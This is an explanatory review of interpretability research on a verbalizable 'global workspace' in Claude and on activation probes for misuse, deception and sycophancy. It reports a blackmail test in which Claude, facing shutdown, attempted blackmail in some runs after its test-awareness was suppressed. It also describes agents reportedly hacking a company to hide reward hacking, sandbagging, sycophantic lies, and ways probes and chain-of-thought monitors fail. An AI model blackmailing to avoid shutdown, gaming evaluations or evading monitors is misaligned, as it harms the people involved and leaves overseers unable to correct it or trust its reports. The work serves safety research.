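Swapping one word direction for another shows whether Claude uses that word in a particular task, but not how much of Claude's reasoning depends on the J-space, the set of internal states built from a few such directions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues therefore also looked for tasks that a swap leaves unchanged, then removed the strongest word directions to see which abilities Claude lost.

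### Tasks that ignore a swap

The previous section described two tasks that swaps did not disturb: continuing a Spanish passage and breaking lines at the right length. In the Spanish experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped only at the tokens of the question, and Claude's answers about the language matched the swap on nearly every trial.

The Spanish text was still available at the earlier tokens in every task. Claude could have gone back to it to name the language, but it used the altered version at the question instead, which makes the contrast between tasks more informative. However, a page of Spanish is strong evidence that the next word will be Spanish, and changing one label may not be enough to outweigh it.

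The line-length experiment, which used eleven passages, is weaker evidence that a task can bypass the J-space. When Claude was adding lines, numbers were almost absent from the J-lens readout, so there was almost nothing to swap. The experiment is more useful for showing when information enters the J-space. For one passage, numbers appeared at 20 token positions when Claude had to report the length of a line, and at more when it had to give the first letter of that number.

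Claude also brought other facts into the J-space when a task called for them. When it predicted the next word of a passage, it correctly chose an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not in the readout. The word did appear when Claude was asked which part of speech would come next.

Another experiment suggests that Claude can hold a fact about a text outside the J-space and an imagined alternative inside it. The researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, or that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, using 24 texts in each of four categories. The instruction typically raised the imagined label in the J-lens by several standard deviations. The reading from a probe on activity outside the J-space stayed within about one standard deviation of normal, although real Python code or a real past-tense sentence moved it by three to six standard deviations.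 A task could therefore survive the removal of the J-space by using the copy of the fact outside it.

The clearest dissociation was a double one, in which the same word had different roles in earlier and later layers. Claude read sentences that implied something without naming it, such as France from croissants and the Louvre. In that example, it then had to name either France or a country the sentence did not describe. Across 63 items, removing the implied word's direction in the early workspace layers left naming almost intact but made Claude about five times as likely to say the word when it was meant to avoid it. Removing the direction in the late layers made Claude less likely to say the word under either instruction, which hurt naming and helped avoidance. Avoiding the obvious answer requires Claude to apply a rule, which is closer to the MD network's proposed role than recalling a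 fact.

### Removing the ten strongest directions

For the broad ablation, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten word directions most strongly present at each token and removed them across a range of layers. Removing a direction v of length 1 from the residual-stream vector h gives

h′ = h − (h · v)v

where h · v is the amount of that direction in h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The researchers did not remove any word that was among the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run. Without this exemption, the ablation could have caused errors simply by stopping Claude from saying the answer. They used three strengths (light, medium and heavy), which differed in the range of layers.

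Heavy ablation cut accuracy on two-step factual questions, such as the one about the spider's legs, from nearly perfect to near zero. At most positions in ordinary text, the ablation changed Claude's predictions much less. Where it did change them, Claude often had to infer something from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Claude still wrote a plausible continuation, but a more generic one.

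The researchers then ran 14 tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting math word problems with and without written reasoning as two separate tests. They compared the results with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that was not ablated.

| Result of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores stayed at or near normal, even under heavy ablation | MMLU multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
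| Scores fell well below those of intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step factual questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, trivia questions, translation, summarizing, writing sonnets |
| Scores held up much better when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly | Math word problems |

The researchers conclude that Claude can still read, classify and extract text without the J-space, but struggles to infer an abstract description of the context and write something that depends on that description. The math result fits this account, because Claude can reread intermediate results it has written down instead of holding them internally.

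The split between the first two rows does not neatly separate routine tasks from reasoning. MMLU and the trivia questions both test knowledge, but of the two, only the trivia score collapsed. MMLU offers four options, whereas a trivia question requires Claude to produce the answer. Translation and summarizing also got worse, though neither obviously tests reasoning.

One possible cause is the exemption, which covers likely next tokens but not words that Claude plans to say later. When Claude begins a line of a sonnet, the rhyme at the end of that line is not yet a likely next token. The ablation could remove the planned rhyme and spoil the poem without affecting Claude's ability to reason. The same could happen to the later parts of a long name or a translated phrase.

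Long answers also have more chances to go wrong. If the ablation had a 2 percent chance of causing a serious error at each token, only 36 percent of 50-token answers would be free of serious errors (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), compared with 98 percent of one-token answers. The math problems are evidence against this explanation, because the ablation harmed longer, written-out solutions less than direct answers.

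Claude's performance on MMLU survives the suppression, which is harder to reconcile with a general reasoning system. The exam includes mathematics and physics, and some questions require several steps. Perhaps Claude can answer most of them by recalling facts and comparing options, as the researchers suggest, or perhaps some reasoning does not need the J-space. Separate scores for the mathematics questions would help distinguish these possibilities. Finding the odd one out is also part of the Cattell test of fluid intelligence, but a list such as "apple, pear, hammer" may require little more than comparing meanings.

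### Was the damage specific to the J-space?

As a control, the researchers removed random directions over the medium range of layers. This control is informative only if it changes the model's activity about as much as removing the word directions does. In a residual stream with 5,000 units, ten random directions would account for an average of only 0.2 percent of a vector's squared length, probably far less than the ten strongest word directions would.

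In a different experiment, on how Claude describes experiences, Gurnee and colleagues compared an ablation with control disturbances of the same size. Removing ten word directions in the first third of the workspace layers made three Claude models describe their own experience, and that of imagined people, more mechanically. The controls left the descriptions close to normal. The quality of Claude's stories fell only slightly, so the ablation had not simply made it a bad writer. In Haiku 4.5, however, the text became incoherent before its style changed, so the same ablation may be too disruptive for smaller models.

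Even with a matched control for the reasoning tasks, broad damage from the ablation would not show that the domains share anything. The ablation removes the ten strongest directions at each token, so it removes different words in a cipher, an analogy and a math problem. If each domain had its own word directions and its own neurons to read them, removing the top ten would still impair every domain. The mixed set of neurons in the section on ablation raises the same problem. The France-to-China swaps are better evidence of sharing because changing the same directions changed the answers to several questions.

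### The four tests of an MD-like system

The J-space meets each of the four tests only in part.

| Test | Evidence in favor | Gap or counterevidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use in many domains | Ablation impaired two-step facts, mathematics, ciphers and analogies | The 14 tests include no reasoning about beliefs or physical events |
| More use on harder problems | Numbers filled more of the readout when Claude had to take a further step | The 14 tests do not compare easy and hard versions of a task |
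| Broad loss of reasoning | Two-step questions fell to near zero | MMLU and odd-one-out scores survived |
| Routine abilities intact | Judging sentences, extracting answers and most next-word prediction survived | Translation and summarizing suffered |

The second test is the easiest to improve. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes a preliminary experiment that varies one source of difficulty. Claude saw sequences in which the first word determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Ablating the J-space impaired Claude's completions when many distracting words separated these two words, but not when the two were adjacent. We would expect this pattern from an MD-like system, although the task tests memory over a gap more than reasoning. To test reasoning in the same way, researchers could ask one-,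 two- and three-step questions about the same passage.

### Neuroscientists on the workspace

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, regard the study as a landmark but note important differences between the J-space and the brain's proposed workspace. The theory predicts a dedicated population of neurons with long connections, concentrated in areas such as the prefrontal cortex. The J-space is instead a set of directions in ordinary units, which also carry information outside the workspace.

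Zeroing a unit in the residual stream removes a little of many word directions, along with grammar and everything else the unit carries. A search for dedicated units could therefore miss a shared reasoning system even if every domain used the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache also found the evidence for ignition incomplete. In the brain, ignition is the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. They suggested showing a model inputs of increasing strength, such as an image at rising contrast, and checking whether J-space activity switches on abruptly. An input at the threshold should then produce a strong response in some runs and little in others.

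In a related test, Gurnee and colleagues used the mixtures of two country names described in the previous section, choosing ones that were evenly balanced on average. About halfway through the model, the J-space activity in most trials was close to the pattern for one country or the other, while much of the activity outside the J-space was still in between. The researchers also asked Claude to do a sum mentally while thinking about something else. The answer was among the top five words of the J-lens in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when Claude had only the sum to do.

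Dehaene and Naccache accept that these results point to a system with limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace. Competition matters more than suddenness when looking for a shared reasoning system, because if a sum and an unrelated thought interfere with each other, they probably depend on a common resource.

### A set of representations or a single system?

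Anthropic invited two other groups to comment, and published their reviews with Dehaene and Naccache's in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One review is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They divide the study's conclusion into three claims, each stronger than the one before:

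- Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model.
- The stream also connects specialized modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them, as in global workspace theory.

Butlin and colleagues find strong support for the first claim but consider the second unproven. Some representations might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two groups might have little influence on each other. The J-lens would group them together because they all affect what the model says. The lens could also make them look unusually influential, since it selects directions with large effects on later processing.

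A shared reasoning system requires something close to the second claim. If arithmetic and creative writing used separate representations and mechanisms, the J-space would be a useful label for many systems rather than one. Butlin and colleagues see some evidence of unity in the attention heads that copy word directions between tokens. But the study selected those heads by their average performance, so each head might copy only part of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified separate modules outside the J-space.

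### A partial replication

The other review is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tested several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens they built from 25 short texts instead of 1,000.

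The replication's results were mixed. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on which item the model said it was thinking of, and telling the model to think about something had a moderate effect on the readout. Experiments with multilingual prompts and misspelled words worked well, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda says the failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities.

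On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate result worked to some extent, but swapping the final answer always worked better. This doesn't show that the model first finds the intermediate result, such as France, and then uses it to find the answer, Paris. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the directions for France and Paris were too closely related. The replication did not include the Spanish passages, the line-length task or the broad ablation, so the evidence for selectivity still comes only from Claude.

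Nanda also warns that a J-lens direction only approximates the one a model uses, so removing it may leave part of the concept behind. A task the model can still do after the ablation may therefore depend on the J-space. This makes the failures more informative than the successes, provided the damage was specific.

One new finding from the replication is relevant to Duncan's account of the MD network. Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's readout when a sentence was ambiguous, for instance when it might be a pun or a line of poetry. Subtracting the directions for these phrases strongly enough to push the activity the other way made the model less likely to recognize the pun or continue the rhyme. The phrases might represent a step the model is about to take, which would make them closer to the MD network's proposed role than an intermediate result such as "spider"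 is. The evidence is preliminary, because it comes from six prompts that the researchers chose for how prominent the phrases were, and only removing the directions had little effect.

### Does the receiver do any work?

Even a task that needs the J-space might use it only to forward an answer. He and Wu (2026) developed a test for this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*. Suppose one module knows who holds each object and another knows where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the first module could send the holder's name and the second could look up that person's location, which He and Wu call recombination. Or the message could already contain the location and the second module could just pass it on, which they call relay. Blocking the message would cause the same failure in both cases.

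He and Wu distinguish the two by transplanting a message from another problem. The original problem places Bill in the hospital and Jeff, who is holding the football, in the room. In the other problem, Bill is holding the football in the kitchen.

| What the second module does with the new message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Relays the other problem's answer | Kitchen |
| Combines "Bill" with its own record of where Bill is | Hospital |

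Researchers first checked the test on four small networks, two built to relay and two built to recombine. It identified the right process in all 4,096 cases. They then applied it to AFGW, a 6.9-million-parameter language model whose modules can communicate only through a learned workspace. Four versions of the model correctly answered 98 percent of questions that required both modules. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy on those questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that one module could answer alone.

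After a transplant, the models gave the recombined answer in 97 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent without one. He and Wu also found that the message changed what the second module looked up in its own memory. Restoring the module's original lookup reversed the effect in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Keeping the original message but inserting the changed lookup reproduced the effect in the same number. In a version with three receiving modules, one message led all three to give their own correct recombined answers in 84 percent of cases.

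Two other workspace models had the same architecture and differed only in their training data, but one learned to relay information and the other learned to recombine it. They had the same accuracy, response to ablation and results in a standard transplant. In another experiment, where the model had a second route for the information, zero ablation suggested that the workspace was almost unnecessary, but the transplant test still detected that the model was using it.

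This means the broad ablation in Claude can show that information passing through the J-space matters, but not that later parts of the model compute anything with it. The individual swaps, such as "ant" for "spider", are better evidence of that computation, because a later part had to supply the new number of legs. The small models don't show that Claude recombines information in general, since He and Wu designed them with only one route between modules, while a large transformer has many.

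### How separate neurons could use a common format

The evidence for the J-space need not conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that formal, physical and social reasoning depend on mostly separate neurons. The J-space is a format for some of the information in the residual stream, which neurons read from and write to, and different neurons can read the same information.

Suppose Carla's box contains "the thing that seals a wine bottle", and the model's early layers turn this description into the direction for "cork". A physical neuron uses that direction to conclude that the object floats. A social neuron uses it to conclude that Bob, who collects corks, will be pleased. Each neuron's activation could be

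a = max(0, w + q − 1)

where w is 1 if the "cork" direction is present, and q is 1 if the question concerns the neuron's domain. Both have to be 1 for the neuron to respond.

| Ablation | Will the object float? | How will Bob feel? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | Correct |
| Physical neuron | Wrong | Correct |
| Social neuron | Correct | Wrong |
| "Cork" direction | Wrong | Wrong |

Han and colleagues' method would find a different neuron for each question, and ablating each one would produce a double dissociation. Removing "cork" would still impair both answers, because both neurons depend on it. The neurons that first write "cork" might also serve both questions, but they act while the model processes the description. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token, so they could have missed these earlier neurons.

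Nanda gives a reason to expect this arrangement. After reading the name Michael Jordan, a model retrieves "basketball" before the question appears. Many later circuits might use that fact, so it is efficient to represent it in one direction that they can all read. A fact that only one circuit uses doesn't need a common format. This could also explain why Claude can track line length outside the J-space when it is only writing more lines.

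The two findings are therefore compatible, but nobody has shown that both hold in the same model on the same problems. Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude, while Han and colleagues studied six open models using short questions. Many of those questions may be easy enough to answer without a common format. Each domain may also have its own word directions, which Butlin and colleagues' distinction allows. Arithmetic is especially uncertain because swaps of small number words failed in Claude.

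### Testing both findings in one model

A direct test could use Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models Han and colleagues studied. Each problem would describe an object without naming it, then ask a question from one of three domains. The model would always have to identify the object, but each domain would require it to do something different with that object.

| Domain | Information and question | Answer for a cork | Answer for a stone |
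|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Corks cost $2 and stones cost $5. What would three of the objects cost? | $6 | $15 |
| Physical | Does the object float or sink in a bath? | Floats | Sinks |
| Social | Bob collects corks and dislikes stones. How does Bob feel on opening the box? | Pleased | Disappointed |

The researchers would write several hundred such problems with different pairs of objects and keep those that the model answers correctly for both objects in all three domains. They would then identify each domain's neurons with Han and colleagues' method, this time scoring every token, and confirm by ablation that the domains still depend on different neurons.

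Next, they would swap "cork" for "stone" in the J-space. The prices and Bob's preferences should come before the description, and the swap should apply only after them. Otherwise the swap would also exchange the two words in the price list, and the model might still answer "$6".

A further intervention would subtract the "cork" direction from the input to the physical neurons only, leaving it in the residual stream for the rest of the model. The expected result depends on which of the possible arrangements the model has.

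| Intervention | Separate neurons, common format | Separate neurons, separate formats | Same neurons for all domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the neurons found with physical questions | Only the physical answer fails | Only the physical answer fails | All three fail |
| Swap "cork" for "stone" | All three answers change to match | At most one answer changes | All three answers change to match |
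| Hide "cork" from the neurons found with physical questions | Only the physical answer fails | At most the physical answer fails | All three fail |

As controls, the researchers would disturb the activity by the same amount in random directions and ask the model to repeat the object's description. If the model could no longer repeat it, the intervention would have damaged reading.

He and Wu's transplant would then show whether the physical neurons compute anything themselves. The researchers would insert the J-space activity from a problem about the price of three stones into the question about whether a cork floats. If the model answered "floats", it would have ignored the transplant. If it answered "$15", it would have relayed the answer to the price problem. "Sinks" would mean that it combined the new object, a stone, with its own knowledge of physics.

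The answers might also change in some domains and not others. If the answers about the price and the physical situation changed to match the swap but the answer about Bob's feelings did not, the model would have a common format for formal and physical reasoning and some other way to reason about people.

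## How well narrow probes carry over to new domains

If a model stores a property, such as whether a statement is true, in the same format everywhere, one classifier, or probe, should be able to read it wherever it occurs. Researchers can check this by training a probe in one setting and testing it in another. The result also matters in practice because AI companies use probes to watch for misuse and can't collect examples of every situation in which it might happen.

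### From activity to alarm

The simplest probe takes a vector h of a model's internal activity, often from the residual stream at a middle layer, and computes a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w holds one weight for each unit, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. If h is (2, 1), w is (1.5, −1) and b is −0.5, then w · h + b is 1.5 and p is 0.82. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model, until labeled examples of the property score close to 1 and other examples score close to 0. Because a conversation has many tokens, the probe also needs a rule for combining them, such as an average.

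The probe raises an alarm when p exceeds a threshold. To set the false-alarm rate at 1 percent, a developer can score 1,000 harmless conversations and choose a threshold that only ten of the scores exceed. The rate will stay at 1 percent in use only if later conversations resemble those 1,000.

Researchers often compare probes by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

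### Probes in Claude and Gemini

Probes take little compute because the model has already computed h while producing its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

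A company can therefore check every conversation, but it can't act on every alarm. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a probe with a 1 percent false-alarm rate flags about 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Anthropic's system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses a probe as a first filter. When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was also deploying probes to flag possible cyber misuse in real time.

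Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They also found that using a probe, and passing only the uncertain cases to a language model, could work better than using the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

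### High-stakes conversations

One of the clearest successes in transfer comes from probes that detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained them on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, using only text written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records, conversations about mental health, requests to use software tools and prompts in several languages. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91.

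Half of the examples in each test collection were high-stakes, so a probe that only recognized medical topics would have done no better than chance on the medical collections. GPT-4o's first attempts at the training text relied too much on particular words to signal the stakes, so the researchers had it vary the tone, length, language and style, and removed examples whose stakes could be guessed from such words. Even so, the probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency".

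GPT-4o labeled both the training and test examples, so the probe may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes, although human labels largely matched its labels. A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at a strict threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55 percent for the best language-model monitor. Adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the new setting improved the probe's AUROC.

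### Harmful requests and familiar phrasing

Probes for harmful intent have transferred much worse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98.8 percent accurate on new prompts from the collections used for training. They caught between 0 and 43 percent of the harmful requests in two other collections, depending on the model and the training data.

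These accuracy scores may exaggerate how much worse the probes became at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. If a probe's outputs are all lower on a new collection, a fixed threshold can miss every harmful request even though the probe still ranks them above the harmless ones. AUROC would reveal this because it doesn't depend on a fixed threshold.

The researchers' follow-up experiments are better evidence about the cause. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its form, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For one collection, probes on three models wrongly flagged 74 to 79 percent of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, the probes flagged 0.2 to 17 percent. The probes had apparently learned the collection's phrasing more than its harmfulness. They also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless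 questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

The models recognized at least 96 percent of harmful requests when the researchers asked them directly. But asking can prompt a model to work out whether a request is harmful, so this result doesn't prove that the same information was available in the activity the probes used.

### Attacks buried in long prompts

A probe can also fail because of how it combines token scores. Suppose each of an attack's 50 tokens scores 4 before the sigmoid, and every harmless token scores −1. The attack averages 4 on its own, but a 10,000-token prompt containing it averages −0.98, almost the same as a harmless prompt.

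Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe for Gemini that averaged over tokens missed 14 percent of attacks in short prompts and 99 percent in long ones, which could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Using the highest score in a prompt keeps the rest of the text from diluting the signal, but a long prompt also creates more chances for a false alarm. One such probe, which used a moving average, missed only 1.7 percent of attacks in long prompts but flagged 13.6 percent of long harmless prompts.

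Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that processes each token with a small neural network, then finds the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Although they trained it only on shorter text, it missed just 3 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of long harmless prompts. Gemini's activity must therefore have carried a usable signal in long prompts too, so the first probe's failure is not evidence that Gemini represents attacks differently in long prompts.

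### Lies told for different reasons

A lie detector can look general when only the topic changes between training and testing. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model's honest and false answers to 12 questions about geography, science or history. Each probe had an AUROC of 1 on the other two subjects. But the lies followed the same template in every subject, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template. All three subjects also involve factual recall, so the test provides little evidence about transfer between domains as different as arithmetic and social reasoning.

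Changing the reason for lying is a harder test. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural-network probes, rather than linear ones, on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. With the most training data and access to the model's internals, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of the same kind.

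The researchers then tested three other kinds of lie, in which the model denied knowing an answer after a user stated a harmful purpose, chose a different answer from its usual one under similar pressure, or contradicted an established description of itself in a game. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.67. When the model changed its answer under pressure, the probes did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

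Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly detected the instruction to deceive. In Llama, the probes transferred best to the game, where the prompt could also tell the model to lie. As training data increased beyond about 560 examples, scores on the original kind of lie kept rising while scores on the new kinds tended to fall slightly, as one would expect if the probes were learning details of the training setting.

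An extra cue can make a probe less accurate in a new domain, as a toy example shows. Suppose one unit is 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer, and another is 1 when the prompt contains an instruction to deceive and −1 otherwise. The two always agree in the training data, so training could produce a probe that gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 3. In a new setting where the second unit varies at random, lies score 4 or −2 and honest answers score 2 or −4. A lie then outscores an honest answer in three of the four pairings, for an AUROC of 0.75. A probe that used only the first unit would have an AUROC of 1.

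Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on deception during role-play in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 in two tests where the model could conceal insider trading, and 0.606 in a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

The researchers then limited the probe to a few principal components, the main directions along which activity varied in the role-play data. The weights still came from role-play, but the researchers used labels from each test setting to choose which directions to include. This raised the score of 0.706 to 0.929 and the score of 0.606 to 0.832. Since the method needs labels from the new setting, it doesn't solve the monitoring problem. The improvement does show that the role-play data contained directions that carried over, and that ordinary training had mixed them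 with others that didn't. The scores were 0.881 and 0.662 when a language model picked the directions that seemed general, without any data from the new settings.

### When the representation changes

Better training can't make a probe transfer if the model represents the property differently in the new setting. The best evidence that this happens comes from research on truthfulness. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type and also did well on the other four. A probe trained on definitions, for example, scored 0.99 on facts.

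The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. To find sycophantic lies, the researchers recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message in which a supposed expert gave an answer. They looked for cases where the model switched to the expert's answer. In the honest comparison cases, the expert's answer matched the model's original one.

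A model that switches its answer might have been persuaded rather than be lying, and then a truth probe has no lie to find. But training also seems to affect the result. Probes trained on the other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues conclude that chat training makes the model's internal activity during sycophantic lying less similar to its activity for other kinds of falsehood.

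The other failure depends on what counts as a lie. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers labeled true statements as lies because those statements violated the user's expectations. A probe that tracked only literal truth would have ranked these examples backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked whether the model was meeting the user's expectations should have scored near 1. The probe scored about 0.55, far from either value.

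Instructions can also change how well truth probes transfer between arithmetic and factual tasks, which is closer to a test across domains. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual tasks without any instruction. A probe trained on another arithmetic task transferred poorly until the model was prompted to assess whether statements were true, which raised its average to 0.96 as well. Probes still failed to transfer to harder tasks.

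Some researchers have compared the probes' directions as well as their scores. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of truth probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and argues that models have no universal representation of truth. Ying and colleagues object that ordinary cosine similarity gives too much importance to directions along which activity barely varies. They use a weighted version instead:

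similarity = wₐᵀΣw_b / √((wₐᵀΣwₐ)(w_bᵀΣw_b))

Here wₐ and w_b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the units in the test data. Suppose there are two independent units, with variances of 100 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, so they look almost opposite, but their weighted similarity is 0.995 because the second unit hardly affects either score. Across pairs of datasets, weighted similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for cosine similarity. Low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence of separate representations unless the probes also fail to transfer.

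### What good transfer says about a model's organization

If a probe trained in one domain works in a very different one, and the researchers have ruled out shared wording and format as explanations, the model probably represents the property similarly in both. Success is weaker evidence when a single probe was trained on every domain at once. Ying and colleagues trained such a probe, and it scored high on all their datasets, including the two kinds of lie that the other probes had failed on. They take this as confirmation that a general truth direction exists.

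A probe can work in several domains without finding a signal they share, because it can add separate signals together. Suppose one unit indicates truth in arithmetic and stays at 0 in stories about beliefs, while another indicates truth in the stories and stays at 0 in arithmetic. A probe with a weight of 1 on each unit works in both domains. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. Researchers could rule it out by training the probe on all but one domain and testing it on the one left out.

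The general direction also did little to improve the model's answers. The researchers shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activity along different truth directions on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to an incorrect answer's. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. These effects are small, and the general direction included information about sycophancy that may not have helped with factual questions. Still, a direction can be useful to a probe even if the model doesn't rely on it to answer.

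A model could use the same truth direction in every domain without that direction being part of a shared reasoning system. Separate neurons can write their results in a common format, as described earlier, so a truth probe could transfer perfectly from sums to beliefs even if different neurons checked the sums and the beliefs. Removing the direction might stop the model from reporting that a statement is false but leave it able to add numbers and follow a story.

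Poor transfer is equally weak evidence against a shared reasoning system. A model could use the same machinery to plan a lie under instruction and a lie to please a user, yet represent the two along different directions. To test whether the machinery is shared, researchers would have to ablate it and check whether the model could still plan either kind of lie.

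## What monitoring shared machinery would add

A monitor on a shared reasoning system might catch new kinds of harm that narrow probes miss. The argument for building one has four steps:

1. A harmful plan in any domain requires flexible reasoning.
2. That reasoning passes through machinery that many domains share.
3. People or other programs can read the content of the reasoning there.
4. One monitor can therefore catch harmful plans that nobody trained a probe to detect.

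In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were looking for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A probe for cyberattacks might have flagged the break-in, and Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading of its work. A monitor that could read the agents' purpose would not need anyone to foresee that they might combine a cyberattack with reward hacking.

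Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, though they accept that some misbehavior will still go unnoticed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that this monitoring will get harder. Better pretraining and some architectural changes help models solve problems without writing out the steps, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. An internal monitor would not depend on the written reasoning.

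### Harm that needs no plan

The first step of the argument is most convincing for unfamiliar schemes. To blackmail someone, a model has to find a secret, work out how the secret could help it get something, and write the threat. But if a user asks how to make a poison, the model may only have to recall the answer. The user supplies the harmful intent, and any reasoning the model does is ordinary chemistry.

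Mistakes are another exception, because a model that miscalculates a dose without detecting the error has no harmful plan for a monitor to read. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes mistakes among the things overseers may need to detect.

Habits may be the most serious exception. Claude can continue a Spanish passage even after researchers swap the language in its J-space, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that sufficiently practiced misbehavior might bypass the J-space too. Reinforcement learning could provide that practice by rewarding misbehavior that succeeds each time the model repeats it.

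### A blackmail test

The evidence for the second step is mixed. Suppressing the J-space impaired several kinds of reasoning in Claude, but the tests did not cover beliefs or physical events. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found mostly separate neurons for different domains. An experiment on blackmail provides more direct evidence about harmful decisions.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 six versions of a scenario in which it works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 percent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", from the workspace layers. After this change, Claude mentioned a test in 3 percent of runs and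 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Recognizing a test seems to affect Claude's decision through the J-space, although Claude still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs. The experiment does not show that planning blackmail also depends on the J-space. To find out, researchers could remove words such as "leverage" and "threat" as well and check whether the 13 attempts disappear.

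### Effort is not intent

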